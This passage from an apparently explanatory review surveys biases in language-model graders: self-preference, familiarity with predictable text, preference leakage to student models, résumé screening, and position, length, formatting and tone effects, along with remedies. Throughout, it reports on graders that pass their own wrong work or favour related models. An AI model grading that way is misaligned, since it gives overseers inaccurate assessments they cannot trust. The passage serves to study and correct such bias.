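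Differences and ratios can also rank graders in opposite orders. A grader that passes 20% of its own wrong work and 1% of others' has a ratio of 20 and a difference of 19 points. One that passes 60% and 40% has a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 20 points. In a comparison between two equally accurate models, the second grader would distort the result slightly more.

Even the same measure can vary with how votes are counted. Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate on the mathematics problems was 86% in the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues but 54.1% in the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues. The original study counted a vote for the model's own answer even if the model had called a tie in one of the two orders, while the rerun averaged probabilities. The rerun also had only 20 problems that the model got wrong, so chance may account for some of the gap.

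Self-preference also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers to everyday requests, was about neutral on formatting rules, and was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

The best measure depends on the decision. For a leaderboard, the difference in false pass rates matters because it shifts the ranking. In the theory section's example of two equal models, the ratio was 2. None of the 12 graders in the rubric study had a ratio that high on formatting rules or medical criteria, but three did on code.

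A developer who wants to catch a builder's errors should look at the harmful rate. A grader misses the errors it shares with the builder even when it shows no favouritism, so a small excess over stand-ins doesn't mean that self-review is safe.

### Remedies aimed at self-preference

Researchers first tried to reduce self-preference by letting the grader reason before its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this lowered the harmful rate, and that longer reasoning worked better. Results from the stand-in comparison were less consistent. Roytburg and colleagues tested five graders with reasoning. Compared with the results without reasoning, the excess was lower for all five on knowledge questions and for four on code, but higher for three on mathematics. These comparisons are rough because the tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of questions.

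Reasoning also did little to reduce self-preference in the rubric study. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at set levels of reasoning effort instead of its default, its accuracy on formatting rules rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63. GPT-5's ratio showed no clear trend. One reason the ratio can rise with accuracy may be that better grading reduces errors on other models' work faster than errors on the grader's own. The ratio then rises even if the grader wrongly passes less work from every source.

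Yang and colleagues proposed a prompt that tells the grader to compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing one. In four models that favoured their own answers, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average with this prompt. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about nine. The average reduction for the other three must have been somewhere between 10% and 19%, depending on how the paper calculated its average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning instead sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

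It isn't clear why the prompt works. The paper describes a majority vote over the five comparisons, but the published prompt allows only one final letter as output. The grader therefore never writes down the five choices, and nothing forces its verdict to follow from them. A developer could enforce the vote by asking for all five letters and counting them with a program.

Panels reduce self-preference more reliably, at least on code. The ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 when GPT-5 graded them alone to 4.18 when five models from different families voted on each test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On formatting rules, the reductions were too small to be significant. The accuracy of the panel's members seemed to matter more than the number of families. Some bias remains because graders share errors. On criteria that every model had failed, the five graders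 agreed on which to pass more often than chance would predict. Dropping the criteria on which graders disagree most also reduced self-preference, but a developer may care about some of them.

Another option is to make the text harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers before grading. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading-comprehension part of that study, two of its three graders favoured their own answers no more than they favoured stand-ins, so there may have been little self-preference to remove.

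Researchers can also change the grader itself. *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg and others, 2025) used activation steering, the same kind of edit to internal activity that Tsui used to make a model correct its own errors. Researchers need examples of self-preference to find a direction for it, and the stand-in results show how easily they could choose the wrong ones. If they use every case in which a grader voted for its own wrong answer, most of the examples will be ordinary mistakes on hard questions, and the direction may represent uncertainty more than authorship. They also need to test any such edit on the grader's correct answers, because a grader that always voted against its own answers, even when they were right, would have a harmful rate of zero.

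## Tests of familiarity: predictable text and related models

A grader may favour its own model's text simply because it finds that text easy to predict. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, and it can calculate the same probabilities for text that it only reads. Suppose a reply has three words, to which the grader gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity combines them into one number:

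perplexity = 1 / (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

The grader's perplexity was 4, which means that its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. If it had given each word a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would have been 2. Models mostly write words to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

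Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference results from familiarity bias, a tendency to favour predictable text whoever wrote it. Under their hypothesis, graders favour their own text because it is usually more predictable to them.

A rival explanation, which is hard to rule out, is that the training that makes a model write a certain kind of answer also teaches it that such answers are good. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed some blue things, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. GPT-4 may have done so because the opening was familiar, or because it judged that a careful answer should mention this limitation.

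### Perplexity compared with human votes

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had chosen between two models' replies. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies, then compared how often graders and people chose the first reply in each group. Four of the six graders favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) reply more strongly than people did. If predictable text were just clearer or better written, people should have favoured it about as strongly as the graders did.

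The researchers then separated the pairs that included the grader's own reply from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, who wrote the reply made little difference to four of the six graders, which chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. The exceptions were two weak models, Dolly and StableLM.

However, Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test the hypothesis on GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. This is a large gap in the evidence, since GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people 94% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42% of the time when they preferred the other one.

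Familiarity also can't be the only influence. A model from the OpenAssistant project was one of the four graders whose ratings followed perplexity more than people's did, yet it slightly underrated its own replies. When answers were of equal quality, nine of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested favoured other models' answers. If a model's own text is nearly always more predictable to it, familiarity alone should make every grader favour its own answers.

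*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) found better evidence that graders favor answers from related models. It used graders from four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, to compare answers to 194 prompts. No grader judged its own answers. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the votes the same answers received from different graders. Gemma's answers received 54.3% of the available votes from the Gemma grader and an average of 45.9% from the other three, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama.

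The grader's perplexity was about 2 on answers from its own family and about 4 on answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues included predictability in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They don't treat the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, because a common cause, such as a shared standard of quality, could make text both more predictable and better rated.

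They also checked the result against human judgments on 248 pairs where two annotators had agreed. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model didn't reduce the family effect at all, so any shared standard must be one that these annotators didn't hold. But the annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so small differences in quality could remain. A direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same, which neither study did.

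### Why a new session leaves the bias in place

A developer can avoid self-attribution bias by moving the work to a new session. This doesn't prevent familiarity bias, which depends only on the grader's weights and the text. Removing the author's name doesn't help either, because the bias comes from the wording.

A new session may still help a little. A conclusion is usually more predictable to a model that has just read the builder's reasoning, and leaving out the production history removes this extra predictability. However, the builder's vocabulary, phrasing and layout remain just as familiar to a grader with the same weights.

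Chae and colleagues give two arguments against the familiarity hypothesis. First, a model's own sets of story ingredients should have been the most familiar to it, yet the average self-preference was not significant. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a short list of ingredients leaves little room for the wording and style that make a longer text predictable. Second, familiarity can't explain why an "own" label raised scores for identical sets. This shows that labels affect scores through something other than familiarity, but it doesn't rule out familiarity bias in unlabelled text.

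### Disguising the author

If the cue is in the text, a developer can try to change the text. Mahbub and Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason for each answer. They selected pairs in which the grader's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Another model then replaced two words of the grader's reason with synonyms. Human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and edited versions.

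The edit made graders somewhat more accurate on these pairs. Kimi K2 chose the right answer 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%, and Mistral Small 33.5%, up from 26.8%. Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The same edits had much less effect on graders that had written neither answer, so damage to the text can't explain most of the change.

Replacing words with synonyms can also make a grader less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Across both kinds of pair, six of nine graders became more accurate after the edit, but DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over stand-ins, by about 6 to 8 points.

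Mahbub and Feng used synonyms to stop the grader from recognising its own text. But an unexpected synonym also makes a text less predictable, so the result supports the familiarity hypothesis about as well as it supports self-recognition.

They then had the grader paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style. The graders chose their own wrong answers more often, though self-preference should have fallen further if style were the whole problem. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the graders chose the answer they agreed with. Rewording an answer can't remove that preference without changing what the answer says, and the preference is hard to tell apart from the shared errors described in the theory section.

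In a third test, each option came with a reason written by the other model. The three stronger graders were more willing to choose the other model's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves. This suggests that familiar wording sometimes outweighs disagreement. But a strong model may also just write more convincing reasons, and the study didn't control for that.

Restyling code helped only one of the two Llama models tested. Another model rewrote their programs in a different coding style and checked that the output stayed the same. When its own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 50% of the time after the rewrite, up from 39%, while Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37%.

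### Models trained on the grader's answers

A text can also seem familiar to the grader because the model that wrote it was trained on the grader's answers. Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, then use a large model to grade the small models' answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this favours the small model, which they call the student.

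GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three teachers grade contests between the students. For each student, they compared its teacher's verdicts with those of the other student's teacher:

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

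If GPT-4o judges that its student won 60% of the contests and Gemini judges that the same student won 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The published score is the average leakage for the two students in a contest.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Copies of Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. The score only compares one teacher with another, so GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite their near-zero result. If both prefer the same kind of answer, neither will appear to favour its own student.

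Li and colleagues then varied how closely the grader was related to the model that wrote the training answers. They distinguish three relationships: the two are the same model, one inherits from the other through training, or both belong to the same family.

| Relation between the grader and the writer of the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer had learned from the grader's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
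| Inheritance: the writer had learned from the grader's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the new student learned from an earlier student and was not trained on the grader's answers, but the grader still favoured it almost as much. A grader from a different company may therefore still be related to the builder, if the builder learned from that company's models at some point. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold.

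When asked whether a text came from their own student, the graders did about as well as guessing. However, a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time. So the students' text carries traces of the teacher, and a grader can favour its own student's text without recognising it.

These results could come from familiarity or from a shared standard. A student that has learned GPT-4o's standard for a good answer will do well when GPT-4o is the grader. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, where graders have more freedom to apply their own standards. But one comparison suggests familiarity. When Li and colleagues trained students on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, rather than on the teacher's own answers, the leakage score was only 5.2%. If a shared standard were the main cause,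 teaching it directly should have produced strong leakage, although this kind of training may have changed the students less.

Rewriting the students' answers removed part of the effect. Neutralising the style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. But paraphrasing didn't help in a test with human verdicts, where GPT-4 graded models trained on its output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer 17.8 points more often than it made the opposite mistake, and the gap was 18.7 points after paraphrasing. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

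### Preference within a model family

Graders that read images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each grader was and how well each model's captions did overall, all 12 graders scored their own captions above the average those captions received.

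The highest self-preference score was 3.02 standard deviations, for InternVL2.5-8B. That is close to the maximum possible with 12 graders, so the model was an extreme outlier in grading its own captions. The score doesn't show how many points the model added, because the adjustment removes the original scale. A caption by Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests one way a model can overrate its own work. The caption described something that wasn't in the image, and Gemini scored it much higher than the other graders did. Gemini would give that score without preferring familiar wording if it misread the image in the same way when writing the caption and when grading it.

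Koyama and colleagues also found that models in some families favour one another's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that this happens because the models share parts and have overlapping training data.

Other work finds much less favouritism within families. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (November 2026) asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. A grader's character changed its scores, but graders favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Graders were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author was from their own family. Since the characters came from training and all the graders scored the same stories, the differences in scores look more like differences in standards than in familiarity.

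### Résumés written and screened by the same model

Job applicants use language models to write résumés, and some employers use them to screen applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when both use the same model. They started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were common. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of ordinary length. The same model then acted as grader and chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

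Eight of nine models chose their own summaries more often than the human-written ones. The models' summaries may have been better written, so Xu and colleagues controlled for measurable features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models still chose their own summaries more often, by 67 to 82 percentage points. With a gap of 82 points, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The pattern largely held when the models only polished the existing summary.

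Counts of words and grammatical features can't fully measure quality, so the researchers also asked human annotators to choose between the summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human-written ones. This is stronger evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether the models favored familiar text or applied a different standard from the annotators.

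The evidence that a grader prefers its own summaries to another model's is much weaker. With controls for measurable features, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own. Measured against the annotators' choices, none of the three models showed a significant preference, but there were too few annotations to rule one out. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o, for example, ranged from −22 to 47 points.

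So the main finding may be a general preference for machine-written summaries. Xu and colleagues compared the human summaries only with the grader's own, which doesn't show whether an applicant who used a different model would have gained as much.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered twice, once with their own summary and once with the grader's, and the grader picked four of the ten résumés. The versions with the grader's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. These figures aren't a forecast, because real applicants don't compete against a second version of themselves and the share who use the employer's model will vary.

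Xu and colleagues tried two remedies for self-preference. In the first, they instructed the grader not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote among the grader and two much smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference. The table shows the gap in points after controlling for measurable features.

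| Grader | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction reduced the gap by between 17% and 62%, so the weights don't completely determine the bias. But in the preference leakage study, a prompt against favouritism had no effect on GPT-4.

The majority vote produced larger reductions, of 60% to 71%, but much of that could come from added noise. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have overruled the grader a quarter of the time, which alone would halve the gap, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o. Random votes would overrule the grader's correct choices just as often, so an employer should check that a panel like this still picks the better résumés.

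## Swap and rewrite experiments: position, length and style

Familiarity bias depends on how closely the grader is related to the builder, but other biases can appear whoever wrote the work. A grader may favour an answer because it comes first, is longer, or has headings and bullet points.

To measure such a bias, researchers change one feature that shouldn't matter and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change anyway, because a grader doesn't always give the same verdict twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred without any alteration:

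excess = share of verdicts that change when the prompt is altered − share that change when it is repeated

If a grader changes 26 of 100 verdicts after an alteration and 10 of 100 on a plain repeat, its excess is 16.

The October 2026 experiments covered two older graders and five current ones. The order test used pairs of answers to 439 user requests. The padding and tone tests used pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, both correct but one clearer. The padding test added redundant sentences to an answer, and the tone test rewrote an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

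| Grader | Order swapped | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Emotional tone on either answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 |

In this test, position bias has almost disappeared from current graders. Padding the worse answer also has little effect on their verdicts, but padding the better one changes more of their verdicts than it did for the two older graders. Emotional tone still changes about a third of their verdicts.

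### Position bias and consistency under swapping

Suppose two models write equally good answers, and a grader picks the first answer 60% of the time. If the developer always shows model A first, A appears to win 60–40. If the grader sees every pair in both orders, A wins 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to the correct 50–50.

The average hides what happens to individual pairs. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the outcomes are:

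| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| B both times | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| The first answer both times | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| The second answer both times | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the grader chooses the same answer in both orders, here 48%. On the other 52%, its choice changes with the order, and the usual remedy is to record a tie. The developer then has 24 wins, 24 losses and 52 ties per 100 pairs, which is fair but of little use for choosing between two particular answers.

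A grader that chooses the first answer 60% of the time could be consistent on anywhere from none to 80% of pairs, so researchers report both the first-answer rate and the consistency rate.

The first studies found large effects from answer order. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that most graders favoured the first answer. The same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that, with ChatGPT as the grader, changing only the order could make the small model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reported that the favoured position differed between models, with GPT-4 tending to choose the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

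Shi, Ma and Vosoughi (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that position bias depends only weakly on prompt length but strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. When one answer is clearly better, the grader usually chooses it in either position. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured this by having GPT-5.4-mini compare how easy school texts were to understand, using texts that people had already rated. The model was consistent on 96% of pairs in the quarter with the largest gaps and 66% in the quarter with the smallest.

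They argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across six graders and two sets of texts, overall consistency didn't significantly predict the accuracy of the ranking, but consistency on pairs with a large gap did. So a developer who wants a ranking should measure consistency on those pairs.

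Close pairs do matter when a developer is comparing two strong models, or two drafts of the same document.

### How consistent current graders are

The quality gap also helps explain why recent measurements differ so much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders with built-in reasoning switched off. For the 16 graders in its consistency test, swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder benchmark JudgeBench. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict 12.6% of the time on pairs from Chatbot Arena. @LechMazur (2026) asked graders to compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, which leaves almost no gap in quality. The median model changed its verdict on 45% of the pairs where it had picked a winner, and GPT-5.4 changed its verdict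 on 66%.

Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested position bias by giving graders two identical answers and allowing ties. The paper reports negligible bias, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer and 0 means no preference, but a grader only had to detect that the texts were the same. On real answers, the same graders fairly often gave contradictory verdicts when the order was swapped. GPT-4o declared ties on 4% of pairs when it saw them in one order. When it saw them in both orders and contradictory verdicts were counted as ties, the share rose to 21%.

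A grader can also be both repeatable and biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts on repeated prompts, with a reliability of 0.992, but chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Repeating a prompt in the same order can't reveal this position bias.

The direction of the bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model graded news summaries and chose whichever came second on 273 of the 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 794 of 908 such pairs, although Norman and colleagues found only a slight position bias in that model on chat answers. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one task and apply the same correction to all others.

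Position bias may also return when developers switch to cheaper graders. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. At the median, current graders that write text cost 37 times as much. All eight typed decision models showed position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24. Averaging the probabilities from both orders necessarily removes this bias but doubles the cost.

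Ordinary graders are less accurate on pairs where swapping the answers changes their verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders' verdicts in the original order matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it flipped. Verdicts that flip are about as accurate as a coin toss, so recording a tie instead loses little. The study also predicted flips from a grader's internal activity after a single reading, which might eventually make the second call unnecessary.

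### Padding and added content

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so verbosity bias refers only to preferring answers that give the same information in more words. To test for it, researchers need to lengthen an answer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. All the graders they tested sometimes preferred the repetitive version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

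Soumik built separate pairs for the two cases. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer without adding facts, typically from about 64 words to 178. In another 25, a program cut a good answer of about 485 words to 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete. The table's length and formatting scores are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

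| Grader | Preference for the longer answer | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five graders recognised a more complete answer, but three also rewarded padding. Claude's score amounts to a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The pairs are also imperfect, because some of the answers meant to be padded came out shorter than the originals.

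The evidence from current graders is clearer, and it shows that the bias has reversed since the early studies. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, GPT-6.1 Sol chose it 19 percentage points less often and Claude Haiku 5.5 18 points less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often.

A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this reversal, because a grader that penalizes padding will reject that answer more firmly. For the current models, the first table shows almost no effect in the second column and a large one in the third. Lukassen and colleagues recommend placing every cue where it can do harm, or on both answers.

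A preference against padding may not be a bias. One padded answer began "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book" and continued in that style. A human reader might also find it worse than the original. The graders did not follow the instruction to ignore length, but they may have been judging clarity, which is a legitimate criterion.

### Length-controlled win rates

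Instead of rewriting answers, a leaderboard can adjust for length afterwards. AlpacaEval has a grader compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to those verdicts. In simplified form:

chance of beating the baseline = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline. The question term allows for some questions being harder than others. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by

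tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The tanh function levels off, so an extremely long answer counts for only a little more than a fairly long one.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the probabilities. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.6, the question term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.46. The model's win rate is logistic(0.2 + 0.46) ≈ 66% before the adjustment and logistic(0.2) ≈ 55% after it.

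The adjustment made the leaderboard much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% by asking it for shorter or longer answers, but the adjusted rate moved only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

However, the regression can't separate padding from added content. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the method as causal inference from observational data, so it relies on the answer lengths the models happened to produce. If a model's longer answers win because they explain more, the regression attributes some of that advantage to length and removes it. Headings and lists also tend to make answers longer, so part of the length coefficient may reflect formatting.

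Simple correlations have the same problem. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between difference in length and verdict was at most about 0.01 for each of the 21 graders. They warn against concluding that verbosity bias is gone, because they used only one prompt and one measure. A grader that rewards useful detail and penalises padding could also show no overall correlation.

### Formatting, tone and invented citations

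To test formatting, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each version appeared first in half of the comparisons. The graders' preference for Markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a grader never declares a tie, a score of 0.76 means it chose the Markdown version 88% of the time.

People may find Markdown easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and GPT-4o 53%. There were only two annotators, one of them the study's author, but the gap for Gemini is too large for the small sample alone to explain. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where structure might help a reader, and weakest for creative writing.

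Formatting seems to have much less influence when one answer is wrong. Yin and colleagues gave wrong answers to mathematics problems a professional layout with equations and step headings, and left the right answers as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 97.6% of the time, and the weakest of their three graders, Gemma 4 26B, did so 91.2% of the time. Like position, formatting seems to matter most when little else separates the answers.

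Tone fits this pattern less well. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the better answer's vote share among current graders fell by 55 to 77 points when the answer had an emotional tone. One angry rewrite of a correct solution began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" No people were asked to judge these rewrites, but many readers would also prefer the calm answer, so the result may partly reflect good judgment.

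The two studies got opposite results for invented citations. When Lukassen and colleagues attached a made-up book, web address or quotation to an answer, current graders chose that answer less often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the drop was 36 points when the citation was on the worse answer. Yin and colleagues wrote made-up studies and academic language into 500 wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose 106 of them. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain these errors, because Claude was wrong only 1% of the time when wrong answers to questions from the same source merely sounded confident. The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that graders count a citation in an answer's favor when it is part of the argument, but against the answer when it looks added on.

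### Soumik's comparison of corrections

Soumik also tested whether changing the grading procedure brings graders closer to human verdicts, comparing a bare prompt with eight alternatives. These included a rubric with five criteria, reasoning before the verdict, repeated runs, a panel, a reference answer and showing the pair in both orders. A low-cost combination worked best. The grader fills in the rubric and reasons in a single response, once for each order, and contradictory verdicts become ties.

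The table shows how often the graders agreed with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Soumik ran these tests in 2025, so the models are no longer current.

| Grader | Bare prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
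| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best result, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude cost about 15 times as much with the same procedure.

With five graders and four corrections, the table contains 20 comparisons with the bare prompt. Even if no correction worked, about one of the 20 would look significant at the usual 5% level. Soumik therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. In a regression that accounts for the repeated use of the same pairs, five gains were significant before this adjustment and three after it: 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash with the combined procedure, and 7.3 for Claude with reasoning first. The gains of 4.7 points for Flash with both orders and 4.5 for Llama with the combined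 procedure were no longer significant.

A simpler method, McNemar's test, counts only the pairs on which a procedure changed the grader's verdict from wrong to right or the reverse. The combined procedure corrected Claude's verdict on 69 pairs and made it wrong on 23. By this test, only the two gains from the combined procedure remain significant after the correction. The paper's text is inconsistent about whether two or three gains remain significant, apparently because it mixes the two analyses.

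More agreement doesn't necessarily mean less bias. The combined procedure moved four of the five graders further towards longer answers. GPT-4o's length preference rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. If people also tend to like longer answers, the shift towards length could have increased the agreement. Ties may explain some of the gain for Flash. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Flash called 4% ties with the bare prompt and 16% with the combined procedure. Claude's share of ties fell from 24% to 12%, so its gain must have another cause.

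Having graders reason first was the most consistent way to reduce their preference for Markdown, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No procedure reduced the length preference in every grader.

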